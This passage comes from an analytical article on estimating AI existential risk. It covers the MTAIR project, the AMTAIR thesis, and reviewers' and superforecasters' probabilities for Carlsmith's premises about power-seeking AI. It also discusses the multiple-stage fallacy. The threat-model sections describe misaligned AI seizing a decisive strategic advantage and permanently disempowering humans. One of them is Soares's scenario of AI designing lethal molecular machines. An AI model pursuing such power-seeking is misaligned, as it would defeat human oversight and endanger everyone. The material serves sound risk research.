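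Cottier and Shah justify the final step by arguing that sudden growth leaves people less opportunity to correct course, a reason Carlsmith also gives. A fast takeoff therefore especially weakens the second of MTAIR's two safety strategies.

Some made-up numbers show how a computer could calculate this part of the model. Put the chance that HLMI is agentive at 50% and the chance that rapid self-improvement is feasible at 40%, and suppose that the two are independent. Fast takeoff then needs a probability for each combination:

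| HLMI is agentive | Self-improvement is feasible | Chance of this combination | Chance of fast takeoff in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 60% |
| Yes | No | 30% | 5% |
| No | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| No | No | 30% | 5% |

The third row is above 5% because people could use non-agentive systems to speed up AI research. Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a 19% chance of fast takeoff. If catastrophe has a 30% chance after a fast takeoff and a 10% chance otherwise, its overall probability is 13.8%.

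The probability of catastrophe would rise to 15.4% if researchers found that HLMI would certainly be agentive, and fall to 12.2% if they found that it would not. Raising the chance of catastrophe without a fast takeoff from 10% to 20% would have a larger effect, bringing the total to 21.9%. With these numbers, it would be more useful to debate the risk of catastrophe without a fast takeoff than to debate agency.

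That conclusion might not hold in the full model, where agency could affect the outcome in other ways, such as by making HLMI harder to correct. MTAIR's second stage was meant to allow such comparisons across the whole map.

### Misaligned HLMI and loss of control

One of the model's two main outputs, **Catastrophically misaligned HLMI**, covers scenarios in which one HLMI system, or a coalition, gains enough power to overcome all opposition (a "decisive strategic advantage") and causes an existential catastrophe.

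**Loss of control** covers what the team calls "creeping failure," including cases in which nobody gains such an advantage. In Cottier and Shah's version, people gradually give AI systems more influence. They may notice problems, but they go ahead with each new use because it is profitable enough. Eventually society depends on a complex system that can suddenly collapse or drift away from human values.

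The distinction affects what people should watch for. An attempted takeover might have a recognizable beginning, while a creeping failure could consist of many decisions that each seemed reasonable. A creeping failure also need not involve a system that seeks power, so Carlsmith's premises do not cover all such failures. The two outputs could overlap, because a gradual loss of influence might make a later takeover easier. Adding their probabilities could therefore count some futures twice.

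### Sorting cards before asking for probabilities

The MTAIR team decided that concepts in AI safety were not yet settled enough for it to show experts the diagram, correct its structure, ask for a probability at each node and calculate the result. Forecasters usually answer concrete questions that events will soon resolve, but many of MTAIR's questions use terms that experts understand differently or reject.

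The team's example was the question "will mesa-optimizers emerge?" Researchers disagree about what counts as a mesa-optimizer, so two people could give the same answer and mean different things. People who are not already worried about the problem may not know the term well enough to answer, and leaving them out would bias the results. A survey about when HLMI will arrive would have similar problems if respondents disagreed about what HLMI is or doubted that it is a useful concept.

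Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble therefore began with pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. Each participant groups cards with terms from AI and AI safety in whatever way seems helpful and explains the choices aloud. Participants can add missing terms or copy a card that belongs in several groups. The interviewer asks what the terms mean, how they are related and whether other people would group them the same way.

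Suppose one researcher groups "deception" with "misalignment" and another groups it with "misuse." The first may be thinking of an AI system that hides its own objectives, and the second of a person who uses AI to run scams. Before asking either researcher for the probability of deception, the interviewer would learn that the two meanings need separate questions.

The method produces an arrangement of cards and notes from the discussion, which are hard to turn into model inputs. The team had found no clear way to summarize the results except through long qualitative discussions. It also wanted to treat comments on its posts as expert feedback, an aim it repeats in the series overview, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. Comments can expose missing arguments, but the commenters are self-selected.

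The team also found it difficult to choose experts. AI safety researchers know the disputed concepts best, but machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists may know more about other nodes. People who are good at proposing ideas may also be worse than general forecasters at assigning probabilities to them. The team considered having experts provide the concepts and forecasters help with the numbers.

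Even a straightforward numerical question could require changes to the map. For example, a hardware expert might say that progress will depend on whether early AI systems speed up economic growth. A single average would hide that dependence, so the model would need another connection and a separate estimate for each case.

When the team described these plans, it had tested its methods internally but not with outside experts. It doubted that the exercise would be informative. The team wrote that the conceptual map might prove more valuable than any numbers, and that even the card sorting might add little to people's understanding.

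### Meta-uncertainty

The team also wanted to include reasons to distrust the model itself. It used the term "meta-uncertainties" for factors that a rational decision maker should consider when using the model, but that do not correspond to a specific question about AI. They include:

- the reliability of long-term forecasting
- the reliability of expert elicitation, including the team's own
- mistakes in the structure of the model
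- poor choices of historical cases for comparison
- cognitive biases
- possibilities that nobody has thought of

If a model gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and long-term forecasts are usually poor, the model's user should have less confidence in the 5%. But this does not show whether the true risk is higher or lower. To revise the number, the user needs another estimate, which may be just as uncertain.

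Meta-uncertainty also differs from ordinary uncertainty about a node. An expert may think there is a 40% chance that self-improvement is feasible and separately suspect that the model misrepresents how self-improvement would work. Changing the 40% to 30% or 50% would not express that suspicion. The team considered several mathematical ways to represent confidence in a probability and, for simplicity, leaned towards a distribution of probabilities instead of a single figure.

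### What the project quantified

The team's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, appeared in June 2022. It describes a model of the issues and an initial software implementation that "can incorporate probability estimates." Its abstract does not estimate the chance of catastrophe. According to Analytica's account of the project, the work behind the report was qualitative, and Englander and others continued it with a quantitative phase. That group included two executives from Lumina, the company that makes the Analytica software.

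By 2022, the team had a structure for probabilities but had not produced the quantified map it planned to base on expert elicitation. It does not appear to have elicited estimates from outside experts later. When project members built a quantitative demonstration, they used estimates that reviewers had already given to Open Philanthropy.

That demonstration accompanied *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, published in 2023. It must be later than the summary report, since it dates the reviewers' estimates to August 2022. Anyone could run it in a web browser, enter probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises and see their product. The example settings gave a 0.37% chance of existential catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 5%, but the 0.37% reflects only the numbers entered and is not a finding of the project.

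The demonstration treats Carlsmith's argument as an "inside view," meaning an estimate built up from the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. It combines this with "outside views," which ask how similar predictions or events have turned out. The outside views draw on five considerations:

- whether creating AGI is like introducing a second intelligent species that could displace humans
- how reliable earlier arguments about existential risk have been
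- how likely it is that this century is the most important in history
- how accurate past attempts to predict the future have been
- how often technologies have transformed society as people predicted

Comparing AI to a second species tends to increase concern, since humans have displaced many other animals. The record of earlier existential-risk arguments may reduce concern. People who warn of disaster can underestimate how hard others will work to prevent it, a tendency the article calls "sleepwalk bias." For example, the Cold War powers avoided nuclear war despite their deep hostility.

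Most of this reasoning takes place outside the calculation. The diagram shows the considerations as notes, with dashed arrows to remind users to think about them, but users must decide for themselves what probability the considerations support and how much weight to give each view.

Suppose someone gets a probability of 5% from Carlsmith's premises and 1% from the outside view. The weighted average is 4% if the premises get three times as much weight as the outside view, and 3% if the two get equal weight. The calculation makes the choice of weights explicit but doesn't show which weights are right.

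The software also has a setting called meta-uncertainty, a term used more narrowly here than in the original plan. The setting replaces each credence with a distribution fitted to the differences between reviewers. This helps show disagreement, since experts on AI risk may give the same claim probabilities as far apart as 15% and 80%. But those differences can't reveal a mistake all the reviewers share or a possibility none of them considered.

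Another problem came up at a workshop about the model, where fellows of PIBBSS, an AI safety research program, found it hard to assess premise 4, on whether misaligned systems will cause great damage. The earlier premises could be true in very different worlds. In some, careful developers already have safe AI systems that help with defense. In others, smaller accidents have led to a strong response, or a dangerous system has appeared too suddenly for people to react. To give one probability, participants had to consider each world, judge how likely it was and combine the results.

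MTAIR's original map has a module on takeoff speed that could help separate these cases. The demonstration replaces that detail with six questions, so participants have to do much of the modeling in their heads. Participants suggested splitting premise 3 into two questions: how likely people are to build misaligned systems, and how difficult it is to build aligned ones. They also wanted to give the outside views as much weight as the model's own estimate, which was more than the default setting allowed.

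### Automating the work with AMTAIR

Valentin Meyer's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), describes AMTAIR, a prototype meant to automate MTAIR's approach by using language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. Meyer says it can reduce weeks of manual work to minutes. In the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, he estimates that formalizing one argument by hand takes 200 to 400 expert-hours, a rough figure based on team reports and the complexity of the models.

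AMTAIR works in two stages. First, a language model identifies the claims in a text and arranges them in ArgDown, a notation that normally shows which claims support or oppose others. Meyer adapts it to show what causes what. A person can check this structure before the second stage, when the system adds each claim's possible states and their probabilities in an extended notation that Meyer calls BayesDown. Other software can then turn this into a network and calculate the results.

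Meyer divided the task this way after his first attempt failed. The language model produced a plausible diagram, but about half of the nodes were subtly wrong and several causal arrows pointed backward. The probabilities had no recognizable connection to the source, and repeated runs gave different structures. A wrong arrow can do more damage than a wrong number because it may change which probabilities need to be estimated.

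The two-stage version still misses connections that authors leave unstated. Meyer gives the example of an author who writes that current methods might achieve alignment, but that economic incentives favor capabilities over safety and make technical solutions insufficient. A human reader understands that the incentives threaten alignment, but the system may record one claim about alignment and another about incentives without connecting them. The system also has difficulty when an author writes only "very likely," because it has to translate the phrase into a probability.

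A sample of BayesDown in the thesis shows why the output needs checking. It lists the probability of human disempowerment as 20%, and the probability of existential catastrophe as 95% if disempowerment occurs and 0.1% if it does not. These figures imply an overall probability of catastrophe of 19.1% (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.001), but the sample lists it as 5%. A program could detect this inconsistency, but finding out which number was wrong would require the source text and probably a human reader.

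The same chapter misstates Carlsmith's argument, Meyer's main complex example. The main text lists six probabilities that multiply to 6.4%, but gives the result as 5%. The footnotes list different premises and probabilities, which multiply to 4.5%. Neither list matches the six premises in Carlsmith's 2021 report. Meyer notes that several versions of the paper exist with slightly different estimates, but this does not explain why the premises differ. These are errors in the thesis's description of the argument and do not measure how accurately AMTAIR extracts it. They do show how easily a formal version can differ from its source and still give a similar total.

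AMTAIR's accuracy is difficult to measure because there may be no single correct diagram. Meyer explains in an appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, that reasonable experts can disagree about an argument's basic structure as well as its details. One way to check AMTAIR is to compare its output with human work. For another appendix, *Bucknall Case Study*, two people independently extracted the structure of a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how current and near-term AI might contribute to existential risk. Such a comparison can show where people also disagree, but two people's readings of one paper are not enough to establish how well the system would work on other texts.

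Meyer calls the validation preliminary and the extraction imperfect. In his *Discussion* chapter, he argues that the system is still useful because people rarely map complex arguments at all, and because its failures can reveal ambiguities in the original. That is plausible when a person checks the diagram against the text. Otherwise, a strange diagram could mean either that the author was unclear or that the language model misunderstood.

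The chapter also says that early results suggest formal models outperform intuitive reasoning about complex risks, but it later leaves empirical tests of the benefits for group reasoning to future work. Its section on "red-teaming results" proposes tests with contradictory, circular and deliberately misleading arguments but doesn't report that anyone ran them. Meyer considers AMTAIR suitable for research and policy analysis with human oversight, and advises caution about using it without review or on politically contentious texts.

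Meyer's account of MTAIR also needs checking. He says the project obtained probabilities through structured expert interviews, among other methods, but the team reports only internal tests of card sorting and related methods in its own description of the elicitation work.

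## What did reviewers and forecasters answer when given the same premises?

MTAIR planned to ask outside experts for probabilities but did not get that far. Open Philanthropy asked researchers and philosophers to review Carlsmith's report, and they gave their own probabilities for its six premises. The reviewers' overall probabilities of catastrophe ranged from about 1 in 5 million to more than 77%. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate forecasts.

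### The reviewers' numbers

Twelve reviewers let Carlsmith publish their comments, but an academic economist declined. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares work on AI safety or governance, Eli Lifland is a forecaster, and Leopold Aschenbrenner later worked on AI safety at OpenAI. The other two, who are anonymous, were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

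The numbered columns are Carlsmith's premises: feasibility of APS systems (1), incentives (2), alignment difficulty (3), trillion-dollar damage (4), disempowerment (5) and existential catastrophe (6). The last column is the product of each reviewer's answers.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stated total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | – | – | over 77% | 77% |
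| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 44% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 11% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% | 1.7% without premise 6 |
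| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% | – |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrive at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will build APS systems by 2070, partly because he suspects that people will need to understand an AI system's goals to build one. The engineer expects APS systems but thinks that warning shots and feedback will prevent serious failures. If both were certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and changed nothing else, Wallace's product would rise to 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%.

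Thorstad's total is so low mainly because of two answers, 0.1% for premise 3 and 0.5% for premise 5. Multiplying both by ten would raise the total only to 0.002%. The two answers reflect doubts in his review, where he wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and was skeptical that disempowerment would be permanent. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"*, Carlsmith's collection of the responses, one reader laughed at the total and advised reviewers to practice calibration. Another, who also found some of the numbers "pretty ridiculous," replied that nothing is wrong in principle with extreme probabilities.

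The reviewers' answers were probably not independent of Carlsmith's, because the report they were reviewing already contained his numbers. Four of them gave his 80% for premise 2, and Aschenbrenner's answers to premises 2, 3 and 4 all match Carlsmith's. They may have agreed with him, but people also tend to stay close to a figure they have just seen. Rohin Shah reached his similar figure of 3% in the Alignment Newsletter without looking at Carlsmith's numbers first, but one person's answers cannot show how much the report influenced the others.

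Reviewers also understood some terms differently. Garfinkel and Carlsmith disagreed about what counts as planning, which is part of the definition of an APS system. Garfinkel compared AlphaGo, which can improve a move by spending longer simulating possible continuations of the game, with a version that lacks this search and plays whatever move its training has already fixed. Garfinkel would not ordinarily say that the second version plans. Carlsmith counts a system as planning if something like a simulation helps determine its output, even if this happens inside a neural network and extra time would not improve the output. Garfinkel's 30% and Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 may therefore refer to different systems.

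### Soares's three premises

Soares was the only reviewer who set the six premises aside. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* uses a shorter version from the report's appendix: APS systems become feasible, alignment is much harder than building something attractive but misaligned, and deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe. He gives these 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thinks even this is too low, partly because he distrusts estimates built from several stages and partly because some catastrophes would not fit all three premises.

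He is confident in the last step because he thinks an AI system good enough at reasoning could design molecular machines to kill everyone. He also thinks there might be little warning, because a system with 90% of the understanding needed to design such machines would not have 90% of their power. Carlsmith replies that technologies usually pass through crude versions first. Early airplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and they improved for many years before one could cross the Atlantic.

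The disagreement matters for premises 4 and 5. If crude versions come first, people may see weaker systems fail and have time to react. Soares expects only a narrow range of capability in which a system could do great damage but people could still stop it. He also doubts that people would respond well to a warning. Most of the probability he gives to survival comes from the possibility that dangerous systems arrive later than he expects.

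### Good Judgment's superforecasters

Good Judgment began its exercise at the request of the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report and answered nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers. The results spreadsheet labels ten of them AI experts and eleven non-experts. They first worked alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and where other superforecasters added forecasts. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's most recent answers.

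| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters working alone, median | Final median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
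| **Stated total** | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| **Product of the column** | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, and the last three a much lower one. Their final medians for the first three multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, while those for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thus accept that people will probably want to build systems that are hard to align, but expect society to stop those systems before they take control. Discussion raised their medians for the first three premises and lowered those for the last three.

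Answers to premise 6 were sharply split. Of the 20 people who gave a usable answer when working alone, nine thought it at least 95% likely that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and seven thought it at most 20% likely. The other four were in between, so few people gave an answer near the median of 76.5%. Carlsmith is less inclined to defer to forecasters on this premise because he regards it as largely a question of ethics.

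Carlsmith also used some judgment in recording the answers. One superforecaster gave two sets of probabilities for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. The original data listed another superforecaster's answers to several questions as 0.01%. Carlsmith replaced these with entries such as "no answer" and "well below .5%" because he thought they fit the written review better.

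Carlsmith says the results lowered his confidence somewhat but did not move him far toward the superforecasters' estimates. The written arguments had not changed his mind much, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would consider the risk lower than he did. He also accepts that if higher estimates would have made him more worried, then to be consistent he should be less worried after seeing lower ones.

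Carlsmith's doubt about long-range questions is reasonable, because nobody has a record of forecasts about existential catastrophe that came true. The lack of persuasive arguments is a weaker reason for discounting the results. Carlsmith himself points out that good forecasters may be better mainly at weighing considerations, a skill that a written review may not show. He also compares the forecasters' 1% with the 5% in his original report, but his own estimate had risen above 10% by then, so the gap was at least tenfold.

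### Which premises account for the spread

Logarithms can show how much each premise contributes to the gap between two people. Kokotajlo's product is about 108 times Garfinkel's, and this factor is itself the product of six ratios, one for each premise:

2.6 × 1.1 × 5.0 × 1.8 × 3.2 × 1.3 ≈ 108

The 5.0, for example, comes from premise 3, where Kokotajlo gave 75% and Garfinkel 15%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each premise has a share of the total:

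share of a premise = log(ratio for that premise) ÷ log(ratio of the products)

For premise 3 this is log 5 ÷ log 108, or 34%. The table repeats the calculation with other low respondents. Kokotajlo is the high respondent throughout because he has the highest total of anyone who answered all six questions. The last column treats the superforecasters' final medians as one person's answers.

| Premise | Kokotajlo and Garfinkel | Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo and Thorstad | Kokotajlo and superforecasters |
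|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 20% | 25% | 0% | −1% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 3% | 3% | 10% | 0% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 34% | 14% | 46% | 5% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 13% | 7% | 8% | 24% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 25% | 35% | 36% | 55% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 6% | 15% | 0% | 17% |
| **Ratio of the products** | 108 | 84 | about 2 million | 209 |

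The −1% means the superforecasters gave premise 1 a higher probability than Kokotajlo did, which slightly narrows the gap. Some columns do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

Premises 3 and 5 together account for about half to four-fifths of each gap. Premise 2 contributes little to any gap except Thorstad's. The split between premises 4 and 5 depends on where Carlsmith set the damage threshold, so it is safer to combine them. Together they account for 37% to 44% of the gap for the three reviewers and 79% for the superforecasters. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people can stop misaligned systems after deploying them.

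The shares also depend on the date in the question. Kokotajlo and Carlsmith gave similar answers to premise 1, 77% and 65%, but differed much more about the near future. In their exchange under *Reviews of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"*, Kokotajlo put the probability of such systems by 2030 at 50% and took Carlsmith's estimate to be about 20%. Kokotajlo thought this gap mattered little in practice, but Carlsmith thought it could matter for decisions, especially if an early arrival makes catastrophe more likely. If it does, the shares would count some of the disagreement about timing as disagreement about the later premises, on alignment or disempowerment.

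### Did the totals match the products?

Nine reviewers answered all six questions, and eight of them gave a total equal or very close to the product of their six answers. Most of them probably calculated the total by multiplying, in which case a match shows only that their arithmetic was right. Testing whether the premises capture someone's view would require an estimate that the person made before seeing the product.

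Garfinkel was surprised that his answers multiplied to only 0.4% and said he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He thought the long chain of conditions might have biased the result downward, and Carlsmith was sympathetic to this idea. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%, partly because he also distrusted the multi-stage format. Lifland's answers multiplied to 30%, which he kept as his estimate for catastrophes that fit the premises, but he put the probability of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35% to 40%.

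Among the superforecasters who worked alone, 17 gave complete answers and a single total that can be compared with the product of their answers. Thirteen of the totals at least roughly match the product. The exceptions include one person who gave a total of 15% when the answers multiply to 0.4%, and another who gave 5% when they multiply to 0.007%. The 15% total is also higher than that person's 10% for premise 6, which is impossible if the total is the probability that all six premises are true. This forecaster may have included other kinds of catastrophe or may not have treated the premises as a chain. A third forecaster, whose answers multiply to about 0.0002%, gave the total as "20% or around 0%."

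The group's final total of 1% is about five times the product of its medians, but this doesn't mean that any member was inconsistent. Suppose three people give two premises probabilities of 90% and 10%, 50% and 50%, and 10% and 90%. The median for each premise is 50%, so the product of the medians is 25%. The three people's own products are 9%, 25% and 9%, so the median product is only 9%. In this example the product of the medians is too high, whereas in the final superforecaster results it was lower than the group's total.

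Good Judgment also asked for the probability that, if AGI existed by 2070, humanity would go extinct or have its future drastically curtailed by 2200 through loss of control of AGI. The median was 6%. This is consistent with the 1% because it assumes that AGI arrives and allows another 130 years for the catastrophe. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, and multiplying the two gives 2.4%. Their 80% chance of APS systems by the same year is harder to reconcile with that 40%. AGI is defined differently and may be harder to achieve, but Carlsmith questions whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

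### Samotsvety's higher estimates

Samotsvety (2022), another group of skilled forecasters, gave a much higher estimate. It surveyed eleven of its members and put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, provided that no other catastrophe prevented APS systems first. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group combined them by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds, which suits probabilities that differ by large factors.

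Most members had read at least part of Carlsmith's report, and the group discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Almost all of them gave at least 5% to disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. Lifland, one of the founders, had expected a lot of skepticism. The group did not publish probabilities for the six premises, so readers can't tell which premises account for its disagreement with Good Judgment's superforecasters.

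The best comparison is between two questions that both assume AGI by 2070. Samotsvety put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 38% in that case, while the median among Good Judgment's superforecasters was 6%. Different timelines do not directly explain this gap, because both figures assume that AGI arrives. The method of averaging does not seem to explain much of it either, because even the lowest individual forecast from Samotsvety was 4%, only slightly below the superforecasters' median.

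Samotsvety counted any existential catastrophe caused by AI, including deliberate misuse, whereas Good Judgment asked only about loss of control. But the wider definition is probably not the main reason for the gap. Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of AI takeover and an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough estimate of 31% for takeover if transformative AI arrives, which is still about five times the superforecasters' 6%.

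Recruitment probably matters more. The group mostly invited people with strong records on forecasting sites, but it also added some through social connections, which brought in more people from effective altruism, a movement where concern about AI risk is common. The group therefore reported separate results for the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining. Their estimate was 23% instead of 38%. This suggests that recruitment accounts for part of the difference, but 23% is still nearly four times 6%, and five people are a very small sample. These five had also taken part in the same discussions as their colleagues, which may have helped them understand the argument better or drawn the members' views together.

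Lifland trusts his group's aggregate more than a superforecaster aggregate, though he admits he is biased. He points out that he and the group's other two founders were among the top four on a forecasting platform's leaderboard, ahead of all the superforecasters who took part. He also cites two questions, about the invasion of Ukraine and Covid cases, on which he thought the superforecasters were overconfident. One superforecaster replied that superforecasters have little incentive to study every question in depth. This may explain some poor forecasts on routine questions, but it is a less convincing explanation for those who wrote reviews of Carlsmith's report. Questions that resolve within weeks or months are also weak evidence of which group is better at judging the rest of the century.

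Samotsvety also did not publish its members' reasons, because they did not have time to write them up. The superforecasters' answers at least show that most of their doubt was about the last three premises. Samotsvety may have been less confident than the superforecasters that people would correct misaligned systems in time, but its published numbers are not enough to confirm this.

### Who was asked

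Any average of these answers depends heavily on the mix of safety researchers, philosophers and forecasters invited. The median total among the twelve reviewers is about 2.8% and the mean is about 17%, counting Soares at 77%. Without Soares and Kokotajlo, the mean would be 6%. Adding the superforecasters who gave a numerical total when working alone lowers the median to 0.5%.

Open Philanthropy wanted informed criticism and did not draw a random sample of experts. People who know this argument well often learned it because they already considered AI risk important, so selecting for knowledge can also select for concern. Lifland's ranking of forecasts has the same problem. He gives the most weight to people with good judgment who have spent a lot of time on AI risk, but people who looked at the argument briefly and found it unconvincing are less likely to have spent that time.

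Selecting people for their forecasting record avoids some of this bias but adds another uncertainty. Forecasters who do well on short-range questions may have learned that dramatic change is usually less likely than it sounds, and whether that habit helps or misleads them here depends on whether AI development follows familiar patterns. Superforecasters also gave lower estimates than domain experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median domain expert gave 12%.

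## Does splitting an argument into stages lower the estimate?

Soares, Kokotajlo and Garfinkel gave very different totals for Carlsmith's argument, but all three suspected that estimating in stages makes the total too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy." Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes someone listing the stages that must come before an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. The objection is that this method can make almost any outcome look unlikely, including ones that later happen.

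Yudkowsky gives three main reasons why splitting an argument into stages can lower the estimate. People judge the later stages without considering what it would mean for the earlier ones to have happened. They also avoid very high probabilities, so each added stage lowers the total. Finally, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, which is a flaw in the model's structure rather than in the numbers people put into it.

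### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the website FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. In a passage reproduced in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explains that 2% is what you get if Trump has a 50% chance at each stage:

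0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.016

By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance of nomination at 75%, which corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention. The likely mistake was to assume that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have no better than even odds at the next. Arbital does not fault Silver for starting with a low number, since Trump surprised many people.

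Correcting the last two stages alone would have raised the original forecast only to 4.7%. In his May 2016 retrospective, quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver said that 2% or 5% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. To reach 10% or 15% with six equal stages, each stage would need a probability of 68% or 73%, about 20 percentage points higher than in his original forecast.

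The example does not show that the stages caused the error. Yudkowsky picked it after the forecast had failed, and an event with a well-judged 10% chance still happens one time in ten. Silver may also have gone wrong by ignoring the data, a mistake he could have made while guessing a single number. He said he had not built a real statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed and argued that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time.

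### What an earlier stage reveals about a later one

A made-up forecast shows how much updating can matter. Suppose someone in 2015 thinks it 90% likely that party leaders can stop Trump, in which case he has a 40% chance at each stage. There is a 10% chance that they can't, and then he has a 90% chance at each stage. His chance of passing the first stage is 45%. Using 45% for all six stages gives a total of 0.8%, but the correct total is seven times higher:

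(0.9 × 0.4⁶) + (0.1 × 0.9⁶) = 0.057

The difference arises because each victory is evidence that the leaders can't stop him. After four victories, the probability that they can't has risen from 10% to 74%, and his chance of winning the fifth stage is 77%.

Carlsmith's later premises require the same kind of updating. Premise 5, for example, takes a trillion dollars of damage as given. He acknowledges that people may fail to update and so treat the premises as less connected than they are.

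The answers alone don't show whether someone has made this mistake. The superforecasters' median of 5% for premise 5 might come from people who pictured the institutions of 2023, unaffected by the earlier failures, or from people who imagined those failures and still expected humans to regain control.

The mistake lowers the total when success at one stage makes success at the next more likely, as in Trump's case, but it can also raise the total. A trillion-dollar disaster could frighten governments into cooperating, which would make permanent disempowerment less likely. Overlooking that reaction would make the total too high.

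### The pull toward the middle

People's reluctance to give very high probabilities has a larger effect in longer chains. In this table, the correct probability of every premise is 95%, but a cautious respondent says 85%.

| Number of premises | Product at 95% each | Product at 85% each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 61% |
| 6 | 74% | 38% |
| 10 | 60% | 20% |

Dividing a premise into smaller ones should not change the result. If a premise has a probability of 40%, the probabilities of two steps that together make the same claim must also multiply to 40%, for instance at about 63% each. But someone who finds both steps unclear may assign 50% to each, which lowers the premise's probability to 25%. An author who wants a low total can exploit this by adding steps.

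An experiment by Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), reported in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, suggests that people can greatly underestimate high probabilities. In it, 29 students watched a computer draw solid and striped marbles from five boxes, then estimated the chance of drawing each kind. In two of the boxes 95% of the marbles were solid, but the average estimates were 83% and 82%. Errors of this size compound over several stages. Ten independent draws have a 60% chance of all being solid if the chance on each draw is 95%, but a 15% chance if it is 82.5%, the midpoint of the two estimates.

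The same students put the chance of drawing a striped marble from those boxes at 24% and 27%, when it was 5%. Multiplying those estimates gives 6.5% for two striped marbles, 26 times the correct 0.25%. A pull toward the middle therefore lowers the product when the correct probabilities are high and raises it when they are low. Thorstad, who gave premises 3 and 5 less than 1% each, could argue that this pull has made Carlsmith's estimate too high.

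*Medicine in words and numbers* describes a survey in which participants read about patients and gave a probability for each possible diagnosis. Some saw two named diagnoses and "other," while the rest saw "other" broken down into specific conditions. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they exceeded it with both lists, and by more with the longer one. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect. A chain of premises similarly unpacks the ways the outcome could fail to happen. If people overestimate each of these when it is listed separately, their estimate for the outcome will be too low.

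### Kaufman's and Carlsmith's replies

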